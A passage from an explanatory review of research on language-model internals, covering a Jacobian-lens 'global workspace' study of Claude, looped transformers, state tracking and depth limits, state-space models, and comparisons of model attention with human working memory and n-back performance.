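Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. Multiplying a vector by $J_\ell$, rescaling the result, and multiplying by the model's output matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the vector tends to make more likely, immediately or later in the text.

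The averaging separates what a vector represents from how the model uses it in a particular text. In the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", for example, a representation of a spider makes the token "8" more likely, but in most other texts it doesn't. It makes the word "spider" more likely in many texts, so "spider" remains after averaging. In the middle layers, the lens does show "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

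The method also gives each token its own direction in the residual stream, called its lens vector. The researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" vectors the stream contained, then swapped the two amounts and left the rest unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then answered 6 instead of 8. On 50 questions with an unstated middle step like this one, the swap produced the predicted answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

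Successive steps also appeared in successive layers. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21 first, then 42 in later layers and finally 49, though the model wrote only 49. A person might work out the same results one after another in time.

The researchers use "J-space component" for the part of a vector that can be built from a few lens vectors. To test whether this component matters more than the rest, they found the model's representation of the middle step in 90 questions without using the lens, then split it into its J-space component and the remainder. The J-space component accounted for only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when the researchers also held the J-space component fixed.

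### Swapping "Spanish" for "French"

If the J-space works like a global workspace, flexible use of a fact should depend on it, while well-practised skills should not. To test this, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 Spanish passages with several kinds of question, and swapped the "Spanish" and "French" vectors while the model processed each question.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
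|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

The pattern was much the same for all eight passages they tested. The lens showed the name of the language about equally often in every task, so the name's presence alone doesn't prove that a model uses it. The model must also have represented the language elsewhere, because it kept writing Spanish.

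A second test used the length of a line of text, which a model has to track to know where to break the line. When Sonnet 4.5 was continuing a text, the lens showed no numbers, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't affect where the lines broke. When the model was asked how many characters were in a line, it normally answered 46. Numbers now appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer to 65.

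These results support a split between two kinds of processing, but the researchers can't yet predict which tasks will depend on the J-space. They suggest that one could define a task as automatic for a model if it doesn't need the J-space, but then automatic tasks would bypass the J-space by definition. The Spanish experiment avoids this problem because most people would call continuing a text in one's own language a practised skill before seeing any result.

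The theory also predicts that many processes can read the same item. In one test, the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the right answer for China each time. But over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap succeeded in only 76 at normal strength and 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens vectors for number words don't match its representations well.

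### Removing it and measuring its size

The researchers also removed the ten most active lens vectors at each position over a range of layers, sparing those for words the model was about to produce. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, slightly overstates this by describing it as deleting the J-space entirely. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the sentiment of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage about as well as before. When they removed vectors across the widest range of layers, its accuracy on questions with an unspoken middle step fell almost to zero, and its scores on summaries, translations and sonnets fell below those of an intact Haiku 4.5.

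The removal hurt the model's performance on school mathematics problems much less if the model could write out its steps. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written text then holds the intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to keep in the J-space. This supports the comparison between a chain of thought and notes on paper.

How much the J-space can hold depends on what one counts. About 25 lens vectors are typically active at one position and layer, and together they explain less than 10% of the variance in the residual stream. But several vectors can belong to one idea. After the model had read just the word "shark", the lens also showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". In lists of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of the words read so far across all the middle layers, and only one or two in any single layer. When a list had 80 words from one category, the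 lens showed nearly all of them after the model had read only the first few. When a list changed from animals to colours, the animals soon disappeared.

### What the workspace theorists accept

Dehaene and Naccache wrote their commentary at Anthropic's invitation and exchanged ideas with the team during the study. They call the result a landmark and accept several parallels with their theory. The J-space holds information that the model can report, its capacity is limited, and many parts of the network can read the same item. Deliberate reasoning depends on it, while much routine processing happens outside it. They also say that implementation matters little to whether a machine can have these functions. They expect a special type of neuron to form the brain's workspace, whereas the J-space shares its units with everything else the model represents.

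Their main reservation is that activity in a transformer doesn't sustain itself. The brain stays active at rest, in patterns that change during sleep and under anaesthesia. Claude only reacts to input, so it has no comparable patterns. They see two partial substitutes for self-sustaining activity. The layers carry out serial steps, and each written token feeds into the next pass, which makes a loop while the model keeps writing. A model also forms no lasting episodic memory of its conversations.

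Dehaene and Naccache also consider ignition not fully demonstrated. Gurnee and colleagues tested for it by blending the input vectors of two country names in different proportions. In the early layers, the model's vector followed the proportions smoothly. From about 38% of the way through the layers, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly at some threshold. An abrupt switch is one feature of ignition, but a stack of nonlinear steps can produce one without self-sustaining activity. The test also involved a choice between two meanings. To see whether a single faint item enters the workspace all at once or gradually, Dehaene and Naccache propose showing one image at different levels of contrast.

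According to the researchers, holding one item in mind should interfere with holding another in people. Claude's arithmetic got only moderately worse when it also had to keep a concept in mind. The researchers put human working memory at three or four items. They suspect that the figure of 25 vectors overstates the J-space's capacity, because many of the vectors may describe a single "state of mind".

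Two of their other suggestions led to new experiments. Animals and people need conscious access to learn a connection between two events that are a second or two apart. As a rough equivalent, the Anthropic team used word sequences in which the first word, such as "violin", determined the last, such as "river". In preliminary results, suppressing the J-space impaired the model's predictions when there were longer gaps between the two words, but not when they were adjacent. The second experiment tested holding back an obvious answer, which requires deliberate control in people. The model read a passage that strongly implied France. Removing the lens vector for "France" from the earlier workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name the country, but made the model about five times as likely to name France when told to avoid it.

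### Adding the loops back

If recurrence matters to a workspace, a transformer with loops might have one more like the brain's. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) tested this in September on two looped transformers. Ouro runs all 48 of its layers four times, and Huginn runs a core of four layers 16 times. They compared these with Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer with 64 layers. They treated each use of a layer as a separate layer so they could calculate the lens as before.

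| Test | Qwen (no loops) | Ouro | Huginn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing an item the model is about to name puts the new one among its top five answers | 69% | 80% | 98% |
| Replacing the subject of a question changes the answer to match | 42% | 38% | 13% |
| Range of blends over which the model switches between two meanings (smaller is more abrupt) | 0.10 | 0.55 | No switch found |

The Qwen results are useful because they come from a different research team and another company's model. The rate of 42% is close to Anthropic's 76 out of 192, or about 40%. But when the researchers added a concept that Qwen wasn't already using, Qwen couldn't report it, although Claude often could. Qwen's lens also showed fewer than one word from a list on average. Wang and Reid attribute this to the limits of the lens, since another way of counting gave 2.0 words. They compare these numbers with Anthropic's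 25, which counts active vectors rather than remembered words.

Both looped models had representations that they could report and use, so the function doesn't require different weights in every layer. Huginn's 13% partly reflects its limited ability, because it answered only 44% of those questions correctly without any swap. Loops didn't make entry more abrupt, since the ordinary transformer had the sharpest switch. Extra training on reasoning did narrow Ouro's range from 0.55 to 0.20, so training may affect abruptness more than loops do.

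The two looped models kept information available in different ways. When Ouro processed a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, the lens found only words such as "footwear" in the first loop and found "Italy" in the second. The lens couldn't trace "Italy" from one loop to the next, and each loop seemed to work it out again. Swaps in a single loop therefore succeeded only 21–29% of the time, compared with 38% when the researchers repeated them in all the remaining loops.

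In Huginn, an answer that appeared in the second or third round stayed readable until the sixteenth. This looks like the sustained activity of the brain's workspace, but Huginn also receives its encoded input again in every round. When Wang and Reid cut off that input halfway through, the answer became unreadable within about one round. When they replaced the input with that of a similar question, the model gave the new question's answer in all 30 variations they tried. Huginn was therefore recalculating the answer from the input in each round rather than maintaining it. The two looped models differ in training as well as design, so specially trained models would be needed to test whether a looped transformer can learn to maintain an answer without receiving the input again.

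## Can a model keep track of a changing situation without a carried state?

Anyone who follows a story keeps a running picture of who is where and who knows what, and each sentence changes it a little. Computer scientists call this state tracking. If $s_t$ is the state after input $x_t$, then

$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

A recurrent network carries a state forward from step to step, but a transformer has to work out the state from the text. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, April 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that the transformer's feedforward design fundamentally limits how well it can do this.

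### A state that climbs the stack

Suppose a model with four layers follows the cups by updating their order after each swap. The table shows the lowest layer in which each new order can appear.

| | Swap 1 | Swap 2 | Swap 3 | Swap 4 | Swap 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | | | | Order 4 | |
| Layer 3 | | | Order 3 | | |
| Layer 2 | | Order 2 | | | |
| Layer 1 | Order 1 | | | | |

Layer 1 can work out the order after the first swap. Attention at the position of the second swap can read that result only from layer 2 onwards, so the order after the second swap can't be computed before layer 2. Each further swap needs one more layer, and the fifth would need a fifth layer, which the model doesn't have.

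Even before the model runs out of layers, its early layers can lack a result they need. At swap 4, layers 1 to 3 must work without order 3, because no layer below the fourth can read it. Writing the order out as a token avoids both problems, because the token enters at layer 1 again.

### A number and a bank

Mozer and colleagues illustrate the problem with two conversations. In the first, the user asks the model to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to answer each guess with "higher" or "lower". Gemini 3, in its fast mode, answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and "higher" to 70, but no number fits all three answers. Gemini 3 Thinking chose 42 in its chain of thought and answered "lower" to 60, but then answered "lower" to 42.

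These are failures to track a state, but depth probably didn't cause them. A player without a number in mind can stay consistent by treating the number as below the smallest guess answered "lower" and above the largest answered "higher". All those guesses are in the text, and their order doesn't matter, so a few layers are enough. Mozer and colleagues acknowledge that in the second game the number was in the text the model could read.

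The other conversation fits the argument better. Fred takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether he should wear boots or sandals, and it gave advice for a river bank. When it was then asked whether Fred would find a cash machine at this bank, it replied that this was highly likely. According to the researchers, the model resolves "bank" to the riverside meaning only in its deeper layers, so when it processes the later question, its lower layers still receive an ambiguous "bank" and connect it with cash machines.

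They add that the model sometimes answered correctly and that newer, more powerful models make this error much less often. They still think the error reflects a fundamental limit. But if newer models mostly avoid the error without any recurrence, the design allows the error but doesn't make it inevitable.

### Reading a word too early

The explanation comes from *Racing Thoughts* by Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024), who had seen Gemini make a similar error in September 2024. They gave Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, short texts in which someone holding a fishing rod sees a bank. They asked whether the bank was a geographical feature and, separately, whether it was a financial institution. The model had to get both answers right, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Other texts renamed a country's capital or implied the gender of a person, such as a soldier. The model did very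 well on the texts alone, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they also included up to five unrelated sentences from Wikipedia.

Lepori and colleagues describe this as a race between two processes that run through the layers in parallel. One uses the mention of a fishing rod to settle what "bank" means, and the other collects information from "bank" to answer the question. If the second collects that information before the first has finished, it picks up a wrong or unsettled meaning.

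Several experiments support this. The model's eventual answer could be read at the last position from around layer 20, about halfway through the model. Blocking attention to the clue lowered accuracy only when done in the first half of the layers, so a meaning that settled later came too late to affect the answer. The unrelated sentences also made "bank" take on the right meaning at a later layer.

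In the most direct test, the researchers copied the vector for "bank" from a later layer into an earlier one. Accuracy rose for all three kinds of text. It rose about as much when they held the copied vector fixed through the layers in between, so the gain came from having the meaning early rather than from extra processing. Random changes to the vector helped far less. The researchers tried many pairs of layers for each question and counted a success if any pair worked, so the test identifies a cause but doesn't offer a practical fix.

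This is good evidence that lower layers are limited by not having a result that exists in higher layers, but it concerns a single dependency and doesn't show a state moving up through the layers over a long sequence. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026) observed that movement directly in *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, an open model that processes video and text, to say which of three identical cups hides a ball after a series of swaps, then trained simple classifiers to read the ball's position from each layer. The position became readable about one attention layer deeper for every two swaps, and after about ten swaps no layer contained it. The model is a hybrid, with 8 attention layers and 24 recurrent layers, so the result doesn't transfer exactly to a pure transformer.

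### Collapsing the steps

Many updates don't have to happen one at a time. Mozer and colleagues accept that for some rules there is a function $g$ that gives the state directly:

$$s_t = g(s_0, x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

For instance, a model can often find a character by looking up her last location in the text. In the 1990s, researchers found it hard to train recurrent networks to remember one early item over a long gap, but a transformer can simply look it up. A model can also split up the state and update two characters' locations independently. For the cups, combining swaps in pairs is the shallowest known solution that transformers can learn, according to *T^2MLR* (2026).

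Mozer and colleagues object that training may not find suitable weights even if they exist. Merrill and Sabharwal's models did find an efficient method for rearrangements of five objects, but they were trained on nothing else. Ye and colleagues provide evidence for both sides. A constant-depth circuit can in theory track three cups, though probably not five, so no theorem ruled out their first model going beyond ten swaps. When they trained the same design on twice as many shell games, it was at least 90% accurate on games of up to 30 swaps, the longest in its training, even with five cups and three balls, so the layers could support a more efficient method. At 50 swaps, however, accuracy fell to between 20% and 44%, because the model had learned a shortcut that worked only for familiar lengths.

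Writing out intermediate steps can make up for the lack of a carried state. In games with three cups and 50 swaps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol got 35% right when it answered directly, which is about chance, and 97% when it reasoned first. Claude Opus 5.5 got only 40% right even with reasoning, so writing out steps doesn't guarantee an accurate record.

### What people do without deliberating

Mozer and colleagues call written steps a "cop out" for inferences that people make automatically and then use consistently. They point out that someone reading a novel doesn't have to keep repeating how two characters are related.

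They cite no experiments on people for this claim, but David Swinney's 1979 findings support the automatic part. Listeners briefly activated both meanings of an ambiguous word, even when the context favoured one, and only the fitting meaning remained active three syllables later, which is too fast for deliberation. But people are less consistent than the objection suggests. Kiel Christianson and colleagues reported in 2001 that after reading sentences like "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed", many people still believed that Anna had dressed the baby.

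The objection is also weakest for long chains of updates, where the depth limit matters most. The inferences people make automatically, such as choosing the meaning of "bank", mostly need short chains, and a deep model has enough layers for those. Following 50 swaps takes more layers than some models have, but it also takes a person's full attention. Mozer and colleagues also argue that writing down every small update wastes computation and fills the context window, an argument that doesn't depend on how people think. GPT-6 Sol wrote about 600 tokens per video on games with only five swaps.

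### Looping the layers

For state tracking, looping the layers only adds depth. All positions still go through each loop together, so the state moves to later layers as it is updated and eventually reaches the last one.

Loops are more useful for chaining stored facts, because a fact the model needs late becomes available again in the next loop. *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?* (Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026) studied small models that follow chains of invented facts. The intermediate items became readable in the right order over successive loops. Replacing one item's representation with a different item's could change the later items and the answer. Replacing it with a representation of the same item from another question left the answer unchanged in over 99.5% of cases, so the model was using the item itself. Loops don't increase the number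 of facts a model can store.

In *Closing the Loop*, Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026) trained a looped model and two ordinary ones on the same 310 billion tokens. The larger ordinary model does about as much computation per token as three loops of the smaller one.

| Benchmark score (%) | 1.4 billion weights, no loops | 1.4 billion weights, four loops | 3.9 billion weights, no loops |
|---|---|---|---|
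| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 69.1 | 83.3 | 82.8 |
| DROP (questions about a passage) | 38.6 | 60.6 | 58.6 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 46.5 | 56.8 | 58.2 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 57.3 | 59.3 | 67.9 |

The looped model stores far fewer weights than the larger one and matches it on mathematics and reading, but it cost 1.4 times as much to train. In a trial with eight loops, performance barely improved after the fourth.

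Researchers still disagree about whether looping helps when computation is held equal. *SMELT* (2026) cites a scaling law in which r loops are equivalent to about $r^{0.46}$ separate blocks of layers, so four loops count for only 1.9. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) found that four loops beat no loops at nearly equal computation in a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only some of the weights. With little training text, extra separate layers can hurt. Hotta, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Before You Leap*, trained models on 100 million words and tested their grammar. Twelve layers scored 75.2% without loops and 76.2% when looped four times, while 48 separate layers scored 70.8%. The loops themselves therefore added at most one percentage point.

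### State-space models

A state-space model keeps a state of fixed size and usually updates it by a linear rule, meaning that it multiplies the old state by a matrix and adds something from the new input. Suppose two cups have the state (1, 0) because the ball is under the first. A swap should change this to (0, 1). One family of models, DeltaNet, multiplies the old state by $I - \beta kk^{\top}$, where $I$ is the matrix that changes nothing and $k$ is a vector of length 1. For $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, this gives

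$$\beta = 2:\ \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \beta = 1:\ \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The first matrix swaps the cups. The second leaves half a ball under each, so the ball's location is lost. Standard versions keep $\beta$ between 0 and 1, so they can't perform the swap. Allowing values up to 2 lets the matrix have a negative eigenvalue, so it can reverse a direction instead of only shrinking it.

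With this repair, training can still process all positions in parallel, because matrices combine in pairs, as swaps do. But many updates aren't linear, and a state of fixed size can't store every detail of a long text. *T^2MLR* notes that classical recurrent networks fail at looking up earlier items because of this storage limit, and many current designs therefore mix state-space layers with attention.

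### Passing a state between blocks

A third option is to process a block of input in parallel and then pass the result to the next block. Ye and colleagues changed their model so that, after it processes a block of video, each attention layer recomputes its keys and values from its own output. The next block can then read the finished result in the same layer, so the state no longer has to move up through the layers from one block to the next. In the shell games below, each block is an image of one swap. The researchers compared this method with other fixes, all trained on the same data with games of up to 30 swaps.

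| Change to the model | Correct after 10 swaps (%) | Correct after 50 swaps (%) | Training time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6 | 38 | 1.0 |
| Run the whole model twice | 57.4 | 42 | 1.8 |
| Allow negative eigenvalues in the recurrent layers | 98.8 | 49 | 1.0 |
| Pass memory tokens between blocks | 69.6 | 34 | 6.8 |
| Let attention layers read their own earlier outputs | 99.6 | 99 | 2.5 |

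With the last change, the ball's position was readable after the fourth attention layer throughout games of 100 swaps. The second and third rows mostly fit the theory about loops and linear states. In principle, negative eigenvalues should have been enough for longer games too, but training evidently didn't find that solution.

Passing the state on between larger blocks of tokens can make a model less accurate. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, built small eight-layer models that feed the top layer's output for one token into a middle layer for the next, and trained them on sequences of 32 swaps of five objects. At 256 swaps, the best version was 97% accurate, compared with under 1% for an ordinary transformer. When the same version passed its state on only every four tokens, its accuracy at 64 swaps fell from 100% to 20%. Within each block of four tokens,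 the model has to combine the swaps using only its layers. On the light-switch problem, where only the number of flips matters, its accuracy at the same length stayed at 99%.

Even carrying a state forward at every token doesn't guarantee that a model can keep track of a changing situation. When each input could be any of the 120 rearrangements instead of a single swap, all the versions stayed near chance.

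### Thoughts as vectors

Latent-reasoning models such as Coconut also return the state to the first layer, but as a vector instead of a token. Each vector, or "thought", requires another pass through the model, and the developer usually fixes the number of thoughts in advance.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning*, found that later latent steps can undo a right answer the model had already reached. They trained a small predictor to estimate whether further steps would help and to stop the model when they wouldn't. On one set of arithmetic problems, this raised the accuracy of a small Coconut model from 71.7% to 78.9%. Across their tests, it cut the number of latent steps by up to 29%.

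Looped models can have the same problem, which Liu (2026) calls latent overthinking in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*. Liu adds a component that learns how much of each update to accept. A model with this component and only 7 million weights solved 97.9% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, and its accuracy was still improving after 20,000 steps. These successes are on narrow tasks, where training can shape the whole computation around one kind of problem.

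### The price of a carried state

Ordinary transformers don't carry a state because carrying one makes training slow. During training the whole text is already known, so a transformer can predict the next token at every position at once. A model with 48 layers processes 4,096 tokens in 48 sequential stages. If the first layer at each position needs the last layer's output from the position before, the same text takes 4,096 × 48 = 196,608 stages. The amount of arithmetic may be similar, but most of the hardware's capacity for parallel work goes unused. After training, a model that carries a state this way has the same delay when it processes a long prompt.

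Passing the state every four tokens cuts the number of stages to 49,152. In Zhang and colleagues' small models, training steps were 2.27 times as fast this way as with feedback at every token, and more than four times as fast with no feedback. Ye and colleagues estimated that recurrence at every token would slow their training about fiftyfold, so they didn't attempt it.

State-space models avoid this problem only because their updates are linear. For arbitrary updates, Mozer and colleagues suggest training an ordinary transformer in parallel first and adding recurrence later. Ye and colleagues' model is an early example. They started from a pretrained model and needed only 2,500 more training steps.

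Carrying a state also made their model worse at recalling the order of events. On a general test of video understanding, it scored 7.7 percentage points below the ordinary version on such questions, but 5.8 points above it on questions about misleading actions, where the final state matters. The researchers attribute this to the recurrent update, which keeps the latest state and overwrites details of earlier moments.

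## Does seeing the whole text at once free a model from human memory limits?

An ordinary transformer keeps the keys and values of every token in its cache, so later text doesn't overwrite earlier text. People can hold far less in mind at once. The difference is enormous when the task is only to store a list, but models still make some of the errors that psychologists have found in human memory.

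### Seven digits or four chunks

In a digit-span test, a person repeats longer and longer lists of digits until they fail. In 1956, George Miller put the usual limit in such tests at seven items, plus or minus two. But several digits can form one item, which psychologists call a chunk. Someone who reads 1 9 4 5 2 0 2 6 as two years has two items to remember instead of eight. In 2001, Nelson Cowan argued that people reach seven only by chunking and silent repetition, and that without these aids most adults hold three to five chunks.

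Repeating a list of digits requires only storage, but saying it backwards also requires a person to manipulate the digits while holding on to them. A transformer uses cache space to store information and layers to manipulate it, so the context window is a poor counterpart to human working memory. Claude's J-space, which held only about six unrelated words from a list at a time, may be a closer one.

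Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine language models. On the digit span task, people averaged 6.88 digits, while every model repeated lists of 20 digits perfectly. The models were also nearly perfect on the other nine tasks, including repeating digits backwards.

### Finding an earlier word by its features

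A sentence easily exceeds four chunks, so readers often need a word they no longer have in mind. In "The key to the old cabinets in the hall is missing", for example, a reader who reaches "is" has to recall "key". Brian McElree concluded in 2001 that people can keep only one to three items in the focus of attention. Richard Lewis and Shravan Vasishth (2005) built a computer model of how readers recover the rest. In their model, the current word supplies cues, such as "subject" and "plural" for the verb "are". The model compares these cues with every item in memory at once and retrieves the best match. It makes only one or two retrievals per word.

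Because the search goes by features, similar words can interfere with one another. Both sentences below are ungrammatical.

| Sentence | "Key" matches | The other noun matches |
|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet are on the table. | Subject | Neither cue |
| The key to the cabinets are on the table. | Subject | Plural |

Readers slow down at "are" in both sentences, but less in the second. One explanation is that they sometimes retrieve "cabinets" as the subject and so don't notice the error. In seven experiments, Wagers, Lau and Phillips found evidence that the problem arises when readers go back for the subject, rather than from misremembering "key" as a plural.

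Interference can also slow reading. *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval* (2025) describes an experiment by Julie Van Dyke in which people read the words "was complaining" in sentences about a resident. They read them more slowly when "warehouse" was also the subject of a clause, as in "the resident who said that the warehouse was dangerous was complaining", because the verb then had two candidate subjects.

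### The same step in attention

Attention also compares one set of features with many others at once. The query corresponds to the cues, the keys to the features of the stored words, and the values to what the reader gets back. Suppose the query for "are" is (1, 1), for "subject" and "plural". The key vector for the word "key" is (1, 0), for "cabinet" (0, 0) and for "cabinets" (0, 1). If we leave out the scaling and all the other words, the softmax gives these weights:

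| Second noun | Scores | Weight on "key" | Weight on the second noun | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cabinet | 1 and 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.84 |
| cabinets | 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Ryu and Lewis (2021), in *Accounting for Agreement Phenomena in Sentence Comprehension with Transformer Language Models*, proposed measuring interference by the entropy of attention, $-\sum_i a_i \log_2 a_i$ for weights $a_i$, which is higher when attention is spread more widely. In GPT-2, attention became more diffuse when the sentence contained a similar distracting noun. The surprisal of an ungrammatical verb also fell when the distractor matched it in number, and people likewise read the verb faster in that case. GPT-2 had learned its features from predicting the next word, whereas Lewis and Vasishth had to choose the features in their model by hand.

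Attention differs from retrieval in people in two important ways. With equal weights, attention returns a blend of "key" and "cabinets", while according to the theory a reader gets one or the other. The second difference is the number of retrievals. Timkey and Linzen (2023), in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*, point out that the smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, so if each head performs a retrieval, the model makes 144 per word. Ryu and Lewis looked at only a few heads that specialise in grammar.

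Merkx and Frank (2020), in *Human Sentence Processing*, compared the two designs as models of human readers. They trained small transformers and recurrent networks of the same size on the same 85 million tokens. They then tested how well each network's surprisal predicted human data of three kinds:

| Measure | People | Better predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time, when people press a key for each new word | 54 | Transformer |
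| Gaze duration | 35 | Neither |
| N400, a brain response that is larger for less expected words | 24 | Transformer |

The comparison accounts for how well the networks predict words in general. Merkx and Frank had thought that direct access to all earlier words was psychologically implausible, so the result surprised them. They take it as support for cue-based retrieval. For the key-press times, the transformer's advantage appeared only in the longer sentences, where a recurrent network is more likely to have lost information about earlier words. Because the study compares the networks only through surprisal, it shows that direct access gives these small models more humanlike expectations, but not whether readers retrieve words the way attention does.

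### Limited memory or the wrong task?

In an n-back task, people see one letter at a time and say whether it matches the letter n places earlier. They have to add each new letter to memory and drop an old one, so the task requires manipulation as well as storage. Here is a short 2-back sequence:

| Letter | K | T | K | R | R | K | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two places back | – | – | K | T | K | R | R |
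| Correct answer | No | No | Match | No | No | No | Match |

The second R and the third K are lures. The R repeats the letter one place back and the K repeats the letter three places back, so both are familiar but neither is a match. People make most of their false alarms on lures.

In 2024, Dongyu Gong and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5 did much worse on 3-back than on 1-back. They concluded that its working memory could hold about three items, similar to people's. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, replied that a model might fail because it was doing a different task. They had models write down the letter from n places back before each answer, so they could see which letter the model had used. The table shows how often that letter was correct.

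| Model | 1-back (%) | 2-back (%) | 3-back (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | 51 | 43 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100 | 99 | 93 |

Qwen mostly did 1-back whatever the instructions were, even after a complete worked example. It never got two answers in a row right in ten rounds of practice with feedback. Gemma 2 27B, which scored about as well as GPT-3.5, began with 2-back and drifted into 1-back about halfway through the 24 letters. It drifted more when Hu and Lewis inserted 1-back errors into its earlier answers.

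Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?*, found the same confusion with positions on a grid. The preferences of two Qwen2.5 models fitted 1-back best, whether the models were asked to do 1-back, 2-back or 3-back.

Misreading the task can't be the whole explanation, though. Llama 3.1 70B was clearly doing the intended task, but it retrieved the right letter only 57% of the time at 10-back. Worked examples of the easier versions raised this to 72%.

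### Finding the letter and misreading it

Gong returned to the question in October 2026 with *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, which tested 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion weights. Each prompt contained an instruction, three solved sequences and the correct answers to all the earlier letters, so a model couldn't drift by copying its own mistakes. The model had to answer "match" or "no match" at once, without first writing the earlier letter. In 76 of 90 combinations of model and n, the answers best fitted the rule in the instructions.

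The study measures performance by sensitivity, written d′:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who says "match" to 84% of the matches and 16% of the non-matches has a d′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2. Anyone who says "match" equally often to both has a d′ of 0. Across the 15 models, the median d′ fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back and 0.52 at 6-back. At 2-back, the models typically said "match" to 79% of lures that were one place off, but to only 4% of other non-matches.

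These errors might occur because the model attends to a neighbour of the target letter, or because the content of other letters affects the decision even when the model attends to the target. Gong examined the attention heads that mattered most for the task. When a model missed a real match, these heads had attended to something other than the target in only 7% to 16% of cases.

When the model mistook a lure for a match, its attention did go mostly to the lure. Gong considers this natural, because the attention heads search for the current letter, and on those trials that letter appears at the lure's position. Rejecting the lure requires information about how far back the letter appeared, which was present in the residual stream. A simple classifier could tell lures from matches almost perfectly at 2-back, and it correctly identified 95% of the lures that the model had mistaken for matches.

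Gong then changed the models' internal activity at 2-, 3- and 4-back to see what would help:

| Change | Median effect on d′ |
|---|---|
| Make the three most important heads focus more sharply | +0.05 |
| Remove half of the letter information from every earlier item except the target | +0.60 |
| Remove the same number of random directions instead | −0.03 |
| Remove the target's letter information | −1.54 |
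| Disable the ten most important heads | −0.93 |

Weakening the other letters reduced false alarms and hardly affected hits. The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, went from 1.60 to 3.38 at 3-back. Gong explains the effect with a simple formula, in which $\alpha$ is the fraction of the distracting content that the change removes:

$$d'(\alpha) = \frac{S + (1-\alpha)\beta}{\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2\sigma_D^2 + \sigma_z^2}}$$

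$S$ is how far the target's letter separates matches from non-matches. The distracting letters reduce this separation by pushing non-matches towards "match", so $\beta$ is negative. They also add random variation, $\sigma_D$, to the other noise, $\sigma_z$. With invented values of $S = 3$, $\beta = -1$, $\sigma_D = 2$ and $\sigma_z = 1$, d′ rises from 0.89 to 1.77 when half the distracting content is removed. Sharpening a head that already attends mostly to the target removes very little of this content. The formula doesn't explain everything, because it predicts that complete removal should help most, but complete removal helped less (+0.46).

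The experiment is strong evidence about what causes the errors, but it isn't a practical fix, because the researcher has to know which letter is the target. It also doesn't show that transformers must have this weakness. Gong trained small two-layer transformers only on n-back, and with a suitable position encoding they did equally well at every n. The first layer copied the earlier letter to the current position, and the second compared the two. The 15 language models have between 6 and 48 layers, which is enough for this method, but training on text evidently didn't produce a clean version of it.

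Interference also affects much larger models. *Unable to Forget* tested models, the largest with more than 600 billion weights, on finding an item that came after similar ones. Accuracy fell in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of interference, with no sign of levelling off. The decline didn't depend on how long the text was or how much text the model could accept.

People and models make similar errors on lures, and many psychologists also attribute the human errors to competition between remembered items. But a person's answers alone can't show whether they retrieved the wrong letter or misused the right one, so the step Gong identified in models is still hard to test in people.

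### Where people and models fail differently

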